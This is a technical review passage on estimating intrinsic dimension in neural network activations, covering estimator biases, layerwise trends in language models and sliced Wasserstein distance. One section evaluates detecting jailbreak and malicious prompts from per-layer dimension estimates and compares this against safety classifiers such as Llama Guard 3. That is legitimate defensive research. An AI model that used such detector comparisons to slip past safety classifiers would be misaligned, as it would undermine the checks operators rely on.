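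In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured the effect by drawing 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension. Both TwoNN and the *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension. The error grew sharply with the true dimension, and changing *k* did not remove it. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger ambient space made little difference. However, Facco and colleagues describe the error on cubes with edges as an overestimate, so it is worth simulating the case at hand before treating an estimate as a lower bound.

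### Noise, curvature and uneven density

Noise raises the estimate at small scales. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added a little random noise to every coordinate. The spiral has intrinsic dimension 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99, because the nearest neighbours were so close that their positions mostly reflected the noise.

Adding more data can make noise inflate the estimate more. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a flat plane and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 in 20 other directions. The estimate stayed near 2, the plane's dimension, for samples of about 1,000 points and rose as they included more. If the plane is a unit square, nearest neighbours in a sample of 1,000 are about 0.016 apart along it, and the noise hardly matters because it separates two points by only about 0.0013. With all 50,000 points, neighbours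 are about 0.002 apart along the plane, so the noise makes up much more of the distance between them.

They therefore recommend computing TwoNN on random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau. On 598 photographs of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels and varying only in pose and lighting, the estimate levelled off at 3.5, compared with an accepted value of 3. On 1,032 handwritten 2s, it levelled off at 13.4 for subsamples of 300 to 500 images, and the full set would have given too high an estimate.

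Activations have almost no measurement noise, because the same prompt produces nearly the same vector every time. However, variation that is irrelevant to the investigator's question causes an equivalent problem. If weekday activations form seven tight clusters around a ring, the nearest neighbour of a Monday activation is usually another Monday activation, so TwoNN measures how the sentences differ within a cluster and does not detect the ring.

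Curvature distorts the estimate at large scales. Around a point on a ring of radius 1, the number of neighbours at first grows almost exactly in proportion to distance, which corresponds to dimension 1. The growth rate corresponds to dimension 1.1 at a distance of 1 and dimension 1.8 at a distance of 1.8, because the far side of the ring curves across the edge of the neighbourhood. The estimate can plateau only between the scale of the noise and the scale of the curvature, and some point clouds have no such range.

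Density that changes within a single neighbourhood distorts the dimension estimate. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points in 20 dimensions from a distribution with a few points very far from the rest. Those isolated points produced some very large ratios, and the fitted line gave a dimension of 6.05. Discarding the largest 10 per cent of the ratios raised the estimate to 22.16 and hardly changed the results for the 14-dimensional cube and a rolled-up sheet. They made this trimming part of their standard procedure, but the formula *N* / Σ ln *m* does not include it.

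### Duplicates

A few near-duplicates can make a high-dimensional cloud look as if it has only about two dimensions. For example, the *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator with *k* = 10 can be applied to a point in a 25-dimensional cloud. If two of the point's neighbours are near-copies of it at distance 0.1, the next seven are at distances just under 1, and the tenth is at distance 1, the estimated dimension at that point is about 2.

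Each of the two near-copies contributes ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 to the sum, and each of the seven ordinary neighbours before the tenth contributes about 1/25 = 0.04. The total is 4.61 + 0.28 = 4.89, so the estimate is (*k* − 2)/4.89 = 8/4.89, or about 1.6. If all nine had been ordinary neighbours, the sum would have been about 0.36 and the estimate about 22.

The error in the estimate for the whole cloud depends on the method of combining the points. If one point in ten has two such near-copies, averaging the separate estimates gives about 23, while pooling the logarithms gives about 11. Pooling is better when the assumptions hold, but it is much more sensitive to this kind of contamination.

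TwoNN has the same weakness. If 1 per cent of the points in a 25-dimensional cloud have a single near-copy at a tenth of the usual distance, *N* / Σ ln *m* falls to about 16. Trimming the largest ratios would fix that, but it wouldn't help with pooled activations from a base model and its fine-tuned version, where every point has a near-copy. If all the copies were at a tenth of the usual distance, the estimate would be about 0.4.

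Exact duplicates have a distance of zero, which makes the ratio infinite or undefined. Software may drop these points silently or return an error. It is safer to remove them beforehand and report how many there were.

### Do the estimates track the true dimension?

Many papers estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer, find that the estimate rises in early layers and falls later, and interpret the rise as the model building more abstract representations. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

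Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which describes how the share of the data within distance *r* of a point shrinks as *r* approaches zero. If the share shrinks like *r*^*d*, the pointwise dimension is *d*. They show that TwoNN, the *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride all estimate this quantity.

The layers of most neural networks are Lipschitz maps, meaning a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor *L*. Inputs within *r* of a point therefore land within *Lr* of that point's image. As *r* shrinks, the share of data near the image cannot fall faster than the share near the original point, so the dimension can stay the same or fall, but cannot rise. The same holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, because the argument applies around each point.

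Standard self-attention is an exception because it has no fixed stretching factor when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Schulte and Rügamer therefore restrict the result to bounded inputs. This restriction seems minor, since most models normalise the vectors before the attention step.

Schulte and Rügamer then repeated the usual measurements on 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text, recording the last token's activation at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They used Gride at six scales, from the ratio of the distances to the second and first nearest neighbours up to the ratio for the 64th and 32nd. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models, as earlier papers had found. In image networks, the estimates also rose within single image categories. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not follow the true dimension even in relative terms, because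 a consistent bias could not turn a flat or falling sequence of true dimensions into rising estimates.

For language models they go further and prove that the true dimension is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero under the strict definition. The proof is correct, but it weakens the criticism. If the true dimension is zero at every layer of every language model, no useful estimator could track it, and researchers must care about some other quantity.

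A better candidate is the dimension at a particular scale, which the theorem does not restrict. A flat strip 10 units long and 0.02 wide looks one-dimensional if neighbouring points are about 0.1 apart. If a layer stretches its width by a factor of 100, the strip looks two-dimensional at that spacing, although its strict dimension was always 2. The stretch is a Lipschitz map, and the rise in the estimate reflects a real change in the data.

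When Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN, they argued that an estimate of intrinsic dimension should count only the few directions in which the data vary appreciably. For example, a molecule with *n* atoms can in principle move in 3*n* independent ways, and an ideal estimator with infinite data would return 3*n*. They considered that number irrelevant in practice because most of those movements are tiny.

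Schulte and Rügamer also looked for what drives the published pattern. They ruled out the ambient dimension because it is 4,096 at every layer of all three models. The average cosine similarity between activations changed little across layers, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The activation vectors, however, grew longer from layer to layer, in step with the distances between neighbours.

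TwoNN depends only on the ratio of the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, so longer vectors alone cannot explain the rise. Suppose these distances are 10 and 11. Doubling both gives 20 and 22, and the ratio is still 1.10. Adding 10 to both gives 20 and 21, which lowers the ratio to 1.05. If these ratios were typical of the cloud, the estimate would rise from about 10 to about 20. Schulte and Rügamer found something like the second case in early layers, where near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts.

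They also computed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which rises when variance spreads over more linear directions. In both language models and image networks, this entropy varied across layers in much the same way as the estimated dimension. They suggest treating the estimates as a sign of how variance is spread over linear directions.

The evidence for this reading is a resemblance between curves, and it does not include an experiment that changed one quantity to see whether the other followed. Du and colleagues found that the activations behind correct answers had higher intrinsic dimension and higher entropy, which fits this reading, but lower effective rank, which does not. Effective rank is normally the exponential of an entropy, so the conflict probably comes from how they calculated entropy and effective rank.

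The theorem relates one layer to the next, so it does not cover comparisons between two behaviours at the same layer. Such a comparison can still be informative, as long as both clouds have the same number of points and the investigator describes the result as a difference at a stated scale.

### Correcting for small samples

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction for small samples, mainly for the participation ratio. The correction makes this linear, global measure more accurate but does not make it an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

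Let *P* be the number of inputs, *Q* the number of recorded coordinates and *γ* the true participation ratio. Chun and colleagues show that the ordinary estimate, *γ*₀, approximately follows

1/*γ*₀ = 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/*γ*.

The formula assumes that all three numbers are large and that the centred activation vectors have similar lengths. The *Q* term matters for brain recordings, which sample a few neurons out of many. In a language model, the investigator records every coordinate, so the bias comes almost entirely from *P*.

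The bias is large enough to create a false difference between behaviours. In Xu's jailbreak data, 47 responses were harmful and 752 were refusals. If both clouds had a true participation ratio of 50, the formula without the *Q* term predicts estimates of about 24 for the harmful responses and 47 for the refusals. The harmful responses would appear to have about half the dimension of the refusals because there were fewer of them.

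The sum of squared eigenvalues in the denominator amounts to an average of squared dot products over pairs of inputs. The ordinary calculation is biased because it includes pairs of an input with itself, whose unusually large products inflate the denominator and lower the ratio. Chun and colleagues average only over pairs of distinct inputs, and do the same for coordinates when those are also a sample. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

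On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also tested it on Llama 3, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate hardly changed as they removed sentences, while the ordinary one fell. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, but its profile across layers kept the same overall shape.

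A local version applies the correction to the points within a small radius and averages the results over the cloud. It is close to a bias-corrected local PCA and does estimate intrinsic dimension. On a noisy synthetic manifold, its estimate approached the true value as the radius shrank, while TwoNN's was much too high. The local version's noise correction needs two recordings of every input with independent noise. Running a language model twice on the same prompt gives the same vector, so an investigator would have to use something like two paraphrases, which would mean treating all effects of wording as noise.

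### What to report

Anyone reporting an intrinsic dimension should state the formula used, including any trimming, the method of combining points and the value of *k*. They should also give the number of points left after removing duplicates. To compare two clouds, they should randomly subsample the larger one to the size of the smaller, repeat this with different subsets and report the spread of the estimates.

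A curve of the estimate across scales is more informative than a single number. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) also stresses comparing neighbourhood sizes, and computes Gride with the Python package DADApy. The R package *intRinsic* (2021) has functions that trace the TwoNN estimate over subsamples and the Gride estimate over neighbourhood sizes. If the curve has no plateau, the investigator should say so and give the range of estimates.

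The estimate also needs a confidence interval. The standard formula gives one that is too narrow for most activation data because it treats points as independent. The usual alternative, the bootstrap, fails here because it resamples with replacement. About 63 per cent of the points in a bootstrap sample have an exact copy in the same sample, so their nearest-neighbour distance is zero. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids this, and the investigator should draw whole texts if each text supplies several activations. Because the subsets are smaller than the full cloud, the spread of their estimates indicates precision at that smaller size. None of these intervals accounts for bias, which can be much larger than the sampling error in high dimensions.

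An investigator can check for bias by running the same code on synthetic clouds of known dimension, with noise and a number of points similar to those of the real activations. If the code returns 25 for 40-dimensional clouds, an estimate of 25 for the real activations is compatible with a true value of 40.

A second synthetic cloud can test Schulte and Rügamer's interpretation. It has the same number of points as the real activations, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix, so it has the same spread along linear directions but no curved structure. If both give the same estimate, the estimate is no evidence of a curved manifold. A much lower estimate for the real activations would suggest structure that the covariance misses, although clusters and leftover near-duplicates could also produce it.

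## What intrinsic dimension has shown in language models

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are often too low and change with the size of the neighbourhood, but few findings about language models depend on the true value. Most are about which of two clouds of activations has the higher dimension, so the estimator only has to rank them correctly. The ranking can still be wrong if the clouds differ in more than the property under study, such as in the variety of words in the input texts.

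### How dimension changes with depth

Research on intrinsic dimension across layers began with image networks. In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues reported that it rises over the early layers and falls towards the output, and that networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer performed better on new data. In 2023, Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues studied transformers for images and proteins, along with one language model on one dataset. They found that intrinsic dimension peaks early, then drops, and sometimes peaks again. They concluded that semantic information takes shape in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak.

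Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, placed it at the peak instead. They ran 20-token excerpts from books, Wikipedia and a mixed corpus through five 32-layer models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. Each point cloud contained the last-token activations from 10,000 excerpts. Gride gave intrinsic dimensions on the order of 10, compared with an ambient dimension of 4,096. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

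Cheng and colleagues call this an abstraction phase because of what they found when they trained small classifiers on the activations of every layer. Classifiers for a sentence's length, or for the presence of a particular word, got worse as dimension rose. Classifiers that judged whether a sentence was well formed, or whether its events came in a plausible order, reached or approached their best accuracy during the peak. So did linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. Excerpts that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, but tended to be neighbours at the peak of other models too.

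This evidence uses the estimates only to pick out layers, so they have to rank the layers consistently, but their size doesn't matter. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem rules out a rise in the true dimension, but not a rise in the dimension measured at a given scale. However, Cheng and colleagues did not hold the scale fixed. They chose the number of neighbours by eye for each model, corpus and layer, looking for a plateau, and report that other choices gave similar results.

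The peak seems to depend on what a model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus, dimension stayed low at every layer. In successive copies of Pythia saved during training, dimension grew and its peak became sharper.

### The effect of word variety

A comparison of intrinsic dimension can reverse depending on how many different words appear at the recorded position. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia text at a noun or a preposition and recorded that word's activation, 10,000 times for each kind. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, 400 times each, prepositions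 had the higher dimension.

Their explanation is that activations for the same word in different sentences tend to lie closer together than activations for different words. If each word appears *m* times, at most *m* − 1 of a point's neighbours can come from text ending in the same word. Gride compares the distances from a point to its (*K*/2)-th and *K*-th nearest neighbours.

If *K* is less than *m*, both neighbours can end in the same word as the point itself, and the estimate describes how context shifts the representation of a single word. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. In the global regime, *K*/2 is at least *m*, so both neighbours must end in other words, and the estimate describes how words differ from one another. With *N* points and *n* different words, *m* is *N*/*n*, so the change from local to global begins at *n* = *N*/*K*.

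In the first comparison, *K* was 128. On average, each preposition appeared about 230 times and each noun fewer than four times. The estimate for prepositions therefore mostly measured the effect of context on single words, while the estimate for nouns measured differences between words. In the second comparison, both kinds of word were in the local regime.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula on 11 sets of 10,000 activations, ranging from a single noun repeated 10,000 times to 10,000 different nouns. The formula has no adjustable parameters, yet it predicted the change at all six values of *K*, from 16 to 512, in Qwen3 8B and seven other models. The *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator showed the same change in Qwen3 8B.

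Adding nouns raised the dimension in the global regime until it levelled off, but lowered it in the local regime. Osman and colleagues conjecture that the local dimension fell because fewer samples of each noun capture less of how its representation varies with context. Small-sample bias could also lower the estimate, because with fewer samples the *K* neighbours fill more of each noun's cluster and reach its edges.

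The mid-layer peak appeared in both regimes, so word variety is unlikely to explain it. The evidence for a second peak near the output is weaker. Cheng and colleagues saw one in all five models, and in OLMo it was as high as the first. Osman and colleagues found a sharp late peak only in datasets at the change of regime, and they consider it an artefact. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a point's closest neighbours ended in the same word. In the most varied datasets, that share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers, so the estimate drifted towards the global regime with depth. Cheng and colleagues cut off each excerpt at 20 tokens, so hundreds of them probably ended in the same common word, such as "the". The same drift may therefore have contributed to their late peaks.

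Comparisons between behaviours can go wrong in the same way. If refusals start with a few stock words and compliant answers start with hundreds of different words, the two clouds of opening tokens may fall in different regimes even when they have the same number of points. The investigator can check for this by counting how many of each point's neighbours come from the same word.

### Multiple-choice decisions

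Intrinsic dimension does not always rise and then fall with depth. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 open models on multiple-choice questions, using the last token of each prompt. They estimated the dimension of both the feed-forward update and the running vector with the *k*-NN maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN and Gride. The dimension of the update peaked in the middle layers and then fell, but only in settings where the model clearly did better than guessing. The dimension of the running vector changed more smoothly and often in one direction. For Pythia on arithmetic problems, it dipped at about the layer where the correct answer emerged.

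Cheng and colleagues found their peak in the running vector, so the choice of component alone cannot explain the difference. The prompts may matter more, because questions in one dataset share a template and normally end in the same token, while Cheng and colleagues' excerpts end in many different words.

Multiple-choice questions are useful for studying decisions because the model answers in a single token. Joshi and colleagues applied the model's final readout to the running vector at every layer, a method called the logit lens, and recorded how often this produced the correct letter. On COPA, a set of 1,000 questions about causes and effects, accuracy jumped as the dimension of the update fell from its peak. They interpret this as the model compressing its representation just before it commits to an answer, but stress that the evidence is only correlational.

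Their results for science questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, are harder to interpret. They describe a flatter profile, with accuracy rising steadily and no marked compression, but also report that the sharpest rise in accuracy always follows the peak.

The compression account depends only on the position of the peak, not on its height. But once the activations have separated into clusters by answer letter, the intrinsic dimension estimate mostly describes variation within each cluster, as it would for the weekdays.

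### In-context examples and fine-tuning

A model can learn a task through fine-tuning or, without any change to its weights, from worked examples in the prompt. Joshi and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt lowered the dimension of the last layer's update across the 28 models. They also gave Pythia models up to 50 arithmetic examples. More examples generally raised accuracy and lowered dimension, but the 2.8B model was an exception, and some smaller models became less accurate beyond a certain number.

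Fine-tuning can lower dimension too, but mainly on text like the training data. *Less is More* (2025) tested this in RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. The researchers sampled 60,000 token activations from the last layer, applied TwoNN to each token's 128 nearest neighbours, and averaged the estimates to get a mean local dimension. Estimating locally allows the dimension to vary across the cloud.

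After the model was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of dialogue from the MultiWOZ dataset, its mean local dimension on held-out dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations of the local estimates. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia text, it changed by about 0.1 or less. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true dimension, because the text, sampling and estimator are the same before and after fine-tuning. Investigators can also use it to test, without labels, whether a model has been fine-tuned on a particular kind of text.

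These two results do not show which way of learning leads to the lower dimension, because one is about last-token updates and the other is about running vectors from every position. Janapati and Ji compared in-context learning with fine-tuning directly and found that in-context learning consistently gave a higher dimension. Both methods could still lower the dimension from where it started.

### Dimension and performance

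In *grokking*, a model memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. *Less is More* studied this in a two-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 197, using between 10 and 50 per cent of all possible sums. Training accuracy soon became almost perfect in every run. With 10 or 15 per cent of the sums, the model did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and its mean local dimension rose and then stayed flat. In the runs that did generalise, the dimension fell sharply.

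The paper presents the fall as a prediction of grokking, but the fall began at about the same time as accuracy on new sums started to rise, so it is better described as a sign that generalisation is under way. It is still useful because the researchers measured it using only training examples, on which accuracy was no longer informative.

Results on two larger tasks gave mixed support to the idea that falling dimension means better performance. In one, a model learned to track what a user wants during a dialogue. Its loss on held-out data was lowest after about 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But the dimension kept falling and task accuracy kept improving until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches.

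The other model learned to recognise emotions. Its dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over the remaining passes. Held-out loss also rose during those later passes, which suggests overfitting. But the average score across emotions, which gives rare emotions equal weight, was still improving while the dimension rose, so the model wasn't getting worse in every respect.

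Comparisons between models are much less informative. In the Llama family, Joshi and colleagues found that models with a lower last-layer dimension tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between datasets. Among all the models that beat the baseline, the correlation disappeared. The original correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between models that can do the task and models that cannot.

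Cheng and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension with average surprisal, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Earlier peaks in dimension were associated with better prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between peak onset and surprisal (*p* = 0.01). Higher peaks were also associated with better prediction, but the correlation between peak height and surprisal was weaker, at −0.46 (*p* = 0.09). The 15 data points came from five models on three corpora, so they are not independent. OPT was the only model with a late peak, and it may account for much of the correlation between onset and surprisal.

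The height of the peak is also one of the few findings here that compares dimensions across models. This comparison needs an estimator whose bias is similar in all the models, which is a stronger requirement than consistency within one model. For this reason, *Less is More* advises against comparing its absolute dimension estimates between architectures.

Even within one model, a low intrinsic dimension isn't always a good sign. In Du and colleagues' study of Huginn-3.5B, correct answers were associated with a higher intrinsic dimension.

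### The tokens of a single prompt

The studies above build each cloud from many texts. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate cloud for each prompt, with one point per token. Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues took a similar approach in 2023 and found that machine-written passages had a lower dimension on average than human-written ones.

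Viswanathan and colleagues ran the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 documents from the Pile, a mixed corpus, through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each prompt with Gride, using the second and fourth neighbours. This dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, much like the dimension of last-token clouds.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling had the opposite effect to the one Cheng and colleagues found. They cut each prompt into blocks and rearranged them, reducing the block size from 256 tokens to single tokens. The peak grew higher as the blocks got smaller. Replacing words with random ones also raised the dimension. This effect was visible with 10 per cent of the words replaced and levelled off at around 40 to 60 per cent.

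To compare the two kinds of cloud, they took a 20-token excerpt from each of the same documents and collected the last token of each excerpt into one cloud. Shuffling the excerpts lowered that cloud's dimension, so the reversal comes from how researchers build the cloud, not from a difference in corpus.

Viswanathan and colleagues give conflicting explanations for the two results. They argue that tokens in a coherent prompt have a low dimension because they share meaning, but that the last tokens of shuffled excerpts have a low dimension because they share less of it. The last tokens may instead have a low dimension because a jumbled context gives the model less to add to each word's activation, so context creates less variation.

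The size of the dimension also can't be compared between the two kinds of cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues give typical values of around 40 for last tokens across a dataset and around 10 for the tokens of one prompt. The studies in this section differ in several other ways that affect the estimate.

| Study | Points in one cloud | Number of points | Estimator and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of 20-token excerpts | 10,000 | Gride, chosen for each layer |
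| Osman and colleagues | Last tokens, with a set number of different words | 10,000 | Gride, from 8th and 16th to 256th and 512th |
| Joshi and colleagues | Last tokens of multiple-choice prompts | 872 to 7,600 | *k*-NN maximum likelihood, *k* from 12 to 24; TwoNN; Gride, 20th and 40th |
| *Less is More*, fine-tuning | Tokens from many texts | 60,000 | TwoNN within groups of 128 |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | 1,024 | Gride, 2nd and 4th |

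Prompts that a model predicts less well also tend to have a higher dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues measured prediction by average surprisal, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The pattern appeared in all four models, starting in the early layers. In OPT, the rank correlation between average surprisal and dimension reached 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 with Gride on the fourth and eighth neighbours. This finding depends only on ranking the prompts consistently, and cutting them all to the same length removes one obvious source of bias.

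Their explanation starts at the last layer, where the scores for the next token are a linear function of the activations, so the scores and activations should have about the same dimension. In Llama, the logarithms of the two dimensions correlated at 0.98. The entropy of the next-token probabilities is the expected surprisal under those probabilities. Averaged over a long prompt, it was close to the actual surprisal.

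The remaining step is from the dimension of the scores to entropy, and here the correlation was only 0.6. Viswanathan and colleagues support it with an idealised case. Suppose the model chooses among *K* tokens and every possible set of probabilities is equally likely. These sets form a space of dimension *K* − 1, and their average entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*,

which is close to ln *K* − 0.42 when *K* is large. It is 1.9 for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100, so entropy grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

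The link between entropy and intrinsic dimension does not hold in general. A model that always gave every token the same probability would have the highest possible entropy, but its probabilities would never vary, so their dimension would be zero. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the link may fail for other shapes.

The relationship can be different, as in the middle layers of Llama. Viswanathan and colleagues used the Tuned Lens, which trains a linear map for each layer to turn its activations into a next-token prediction. Around layer 20, prompts with a higher intrinsic dimension tended to produce predictions with lower entropy, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the GPT-2 models, the correlation was positive from the early layers on.

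### Detecting malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues then tested whether a prompt's intrinsic dimension could be used to detect an attack before the model answers. They recorded each prompt's intrinsic dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a linear classifier on these values. They used three public attack datasets, with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens and equal numbers of malicious and benign examples.

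They compared the classifier with two safety models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and with a second linear classifier that used the entropy of the Tuned Lens predictions at each layer. The table gives the accuracy of each, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Dataset | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | Entropy by layer | Dimension by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58% | 64% | 96% | 94% |
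| Jailbreak | 52% | 53% | 65% | 92% |
| Attack | 67% | 80% | 98% | 90% |

Viswanathan and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled prompts from the dataset they tested it on, while the safety models applied their own general policies, so the large lead over the safety models is not a fair measure of the method. Entropy is the better baseline because its classifier had the same training, and it was more accurate on two of the three datasets.

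On the Jailbreak dataset, dimension did far better than entropy overall, but entropy did better on shorter prompts. At 400 to 500 tokens, dimension scored 68 per cent and entropy 98 per cent. At 100 to 200 tokens, they scored 60 and 94 per cent. Shorter prompts make the dimension estimate noisier, but that cannot explain why entropy improves so much. The long and short prompts in this dataset may be different kinds of prompt. The 92 per cent result should not count as evidence of a general advantage for dimension until someone explains the reversal.

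The Attack dataset contained only attacks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took its benign examples from the Pile. A classifier could score well there by telling instructions to a chatbot from ordinary documents, without detecting anything malicious. The researchers also tested each classifier on the two datasets it wasn't trained on, and report that the dimension classifier transferred well, particularly from Malicious and Attack. Its accuracy is therefore less likely to come entirely from a quirk of one dataset, but it could still come from differences in style that the datasets share.

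Repeated words are another possible explanation, because malicious and benign prompts can contain different amounts of repetition. If an attack prompt repeats phrases, many of its tokens will have near-copies close by, which changes the distances that Gride compares. Repetition cannot explain the shuffling result, because shuffling keeps every word.

The classifier can use any number that differs reliably between the two classes, even if the difference comes from bias in the estimates. It does not need the true dimension or a correct ranking of prompts. High accuracy therefore shows that the estimates carry information about the label, but not that malicious prompts have a different intrinsic dimension. The comparison also lacks a linear probe trained directly on the activations, which would show whether reducing each layer to one number loses information that a detector could use.

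## Measuring the distance between clouds with sliced Wasserstein

Intrinsic dimension describes a single cloud, while the Wasserstein distance compares two. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, the Wasserstein distance is slow to compute and needs an impractical number of points. The sliced version largely avoids both problems, but it misses some differences that the full distance detects.

### Optimal transport

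Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. A transport plan lists how much mass moves from each point of the first cloud to each point of the second. The cost of a plan is the average squared distance that the mass travels, and W2 is the square root of the lowest cost that any plan achieves. If both clouds have *n* points, one of the cheapest plans moves every point whole, so the task is to pair the points up:

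W2² = the smallest value of (1/*n*) Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖² over all ways of pairing each *x*ᵢ with a *y*ᵢ.

A related distance, W1, averages the plain distance instead of its square, which gives long moves less weight.

Finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation. *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) gives the worst case for standard methods as about *n*³ log *n* steps for *n* points, so doubling the number of points multiplies the number of steps by more than eight.

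The number of points needed is a more serious obstacle. *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* (Tran, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the sampling error of the Wasserstein distance as roughly *n*^(−1/*d*) with *n* points in *d* dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^*d* times as many points, or 4 times as many in two dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten and 33 million times in 25.

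The error is so large because a point in one sample has no close counterpart in the other. Suppose we draw two samples of 1,000 points from the same Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. The true distance is zero, but two random points are typically 90.5 apart, and even the nearest point in the other sample is about 88 away, so W2 between the samples is between 88 and 90.5. Moving one sample by 10 adds about 100 to a squared distance of at least 7,700, which raises W2 by less than 1 per cent.

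With real activations, the error falls faster as data is added than in this example, because it depends more on intrinsic dimension than on ambient dimension. But even at an intrinsic dimension of 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

### Sorting on a line

On a line, the best pairing is easy to find by sorting both sets of numbers and pairing the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. For {0, 1, 4} and {1, 3, 5}, the pairs are 0 with 1, 1 with 3 and 4 with 5. The squared differences are 1, 4 and 1, so W2² = 6/3 = 2 and W2 is about 1.41.

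Both sets contain a 1, but leaving it in place raises the average squared difference to 3.33, because 0 then has to move to 3 and the squared differences are 9, 0 and 1. Sorting always gives the smallest average because uncrossing two crossed pairs never increases the sum of squared differences. If *a* < *b* and *s* < *t*, pairing *a* with *t* and *b* with *s* makes that sum exactly 2(*b* − *a*)(*t* − *s*) larger than pairing them in order.

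If the two sets have different sizes, we match their quantiles in the same way. The median of one moves to the median of the other, the 90th percentile to the 90th percentile, and so on.

### Slicing

The sliced distance reduces a high-dimensional problem to many sorting problems:

1. Draw a random direction by taking *d* independent values from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length.
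2. Take the dot product of every activation in both clouds with that direction. This turns each cloud into a list of numbers.
3. Sort both lists, pair them in order and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat for *L* directions, average the *L* results and take the square root.

With 5,000 activations of length 4,096 and 1,000 directions, the second step takes about 20 billion multiplications per cloud, which a graphics processor finishes in seconds. With infinitely many directions, the result is SW2. Like W2, SW2 is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

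Nadjahi et al. and Tran et al. both stress that the sampling error of the sliced distance shrinks at a rate that does not depend on dimension. Tran et al. give the rate as *n*^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of points halves the error. However, SW2 itself shrinks as the dimension grows, as the next formula shows.

### The mean-shift formula

SW2² splits exactly into a part due to the clouds' means and a part due to their shapes. Along any one direction, the difference within each pair of the sorted lists is *δ* + *e*ᵢ, where *δ* is the difference between the two lists' means and *e*ᵢ is the difference left after subtracting each list's own mean. The *e*ᵢ average to zero, so the average of (*δ* + *e*ᵢ)² is *δ*² plus the average of *e*ᵢ². The second term is W2² between the centred lists. In the example above, the means are 5/3 and 3, so *δ*² is 1.78 and the shapes contribute the remaining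 0.22.

The next step is to average over directions. Let *Δ* be the vector from one cloud's mean to the other's, and choose axes so that *Δ* lies along the first one. Then *δ*² is ‖*Δ*‖² times the square of the direction's first coordinate. The squares of a direction's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/*d*. Therefore

SW2² = ‖*Δ*‖²/*d* + SW2² between the centred clouds.

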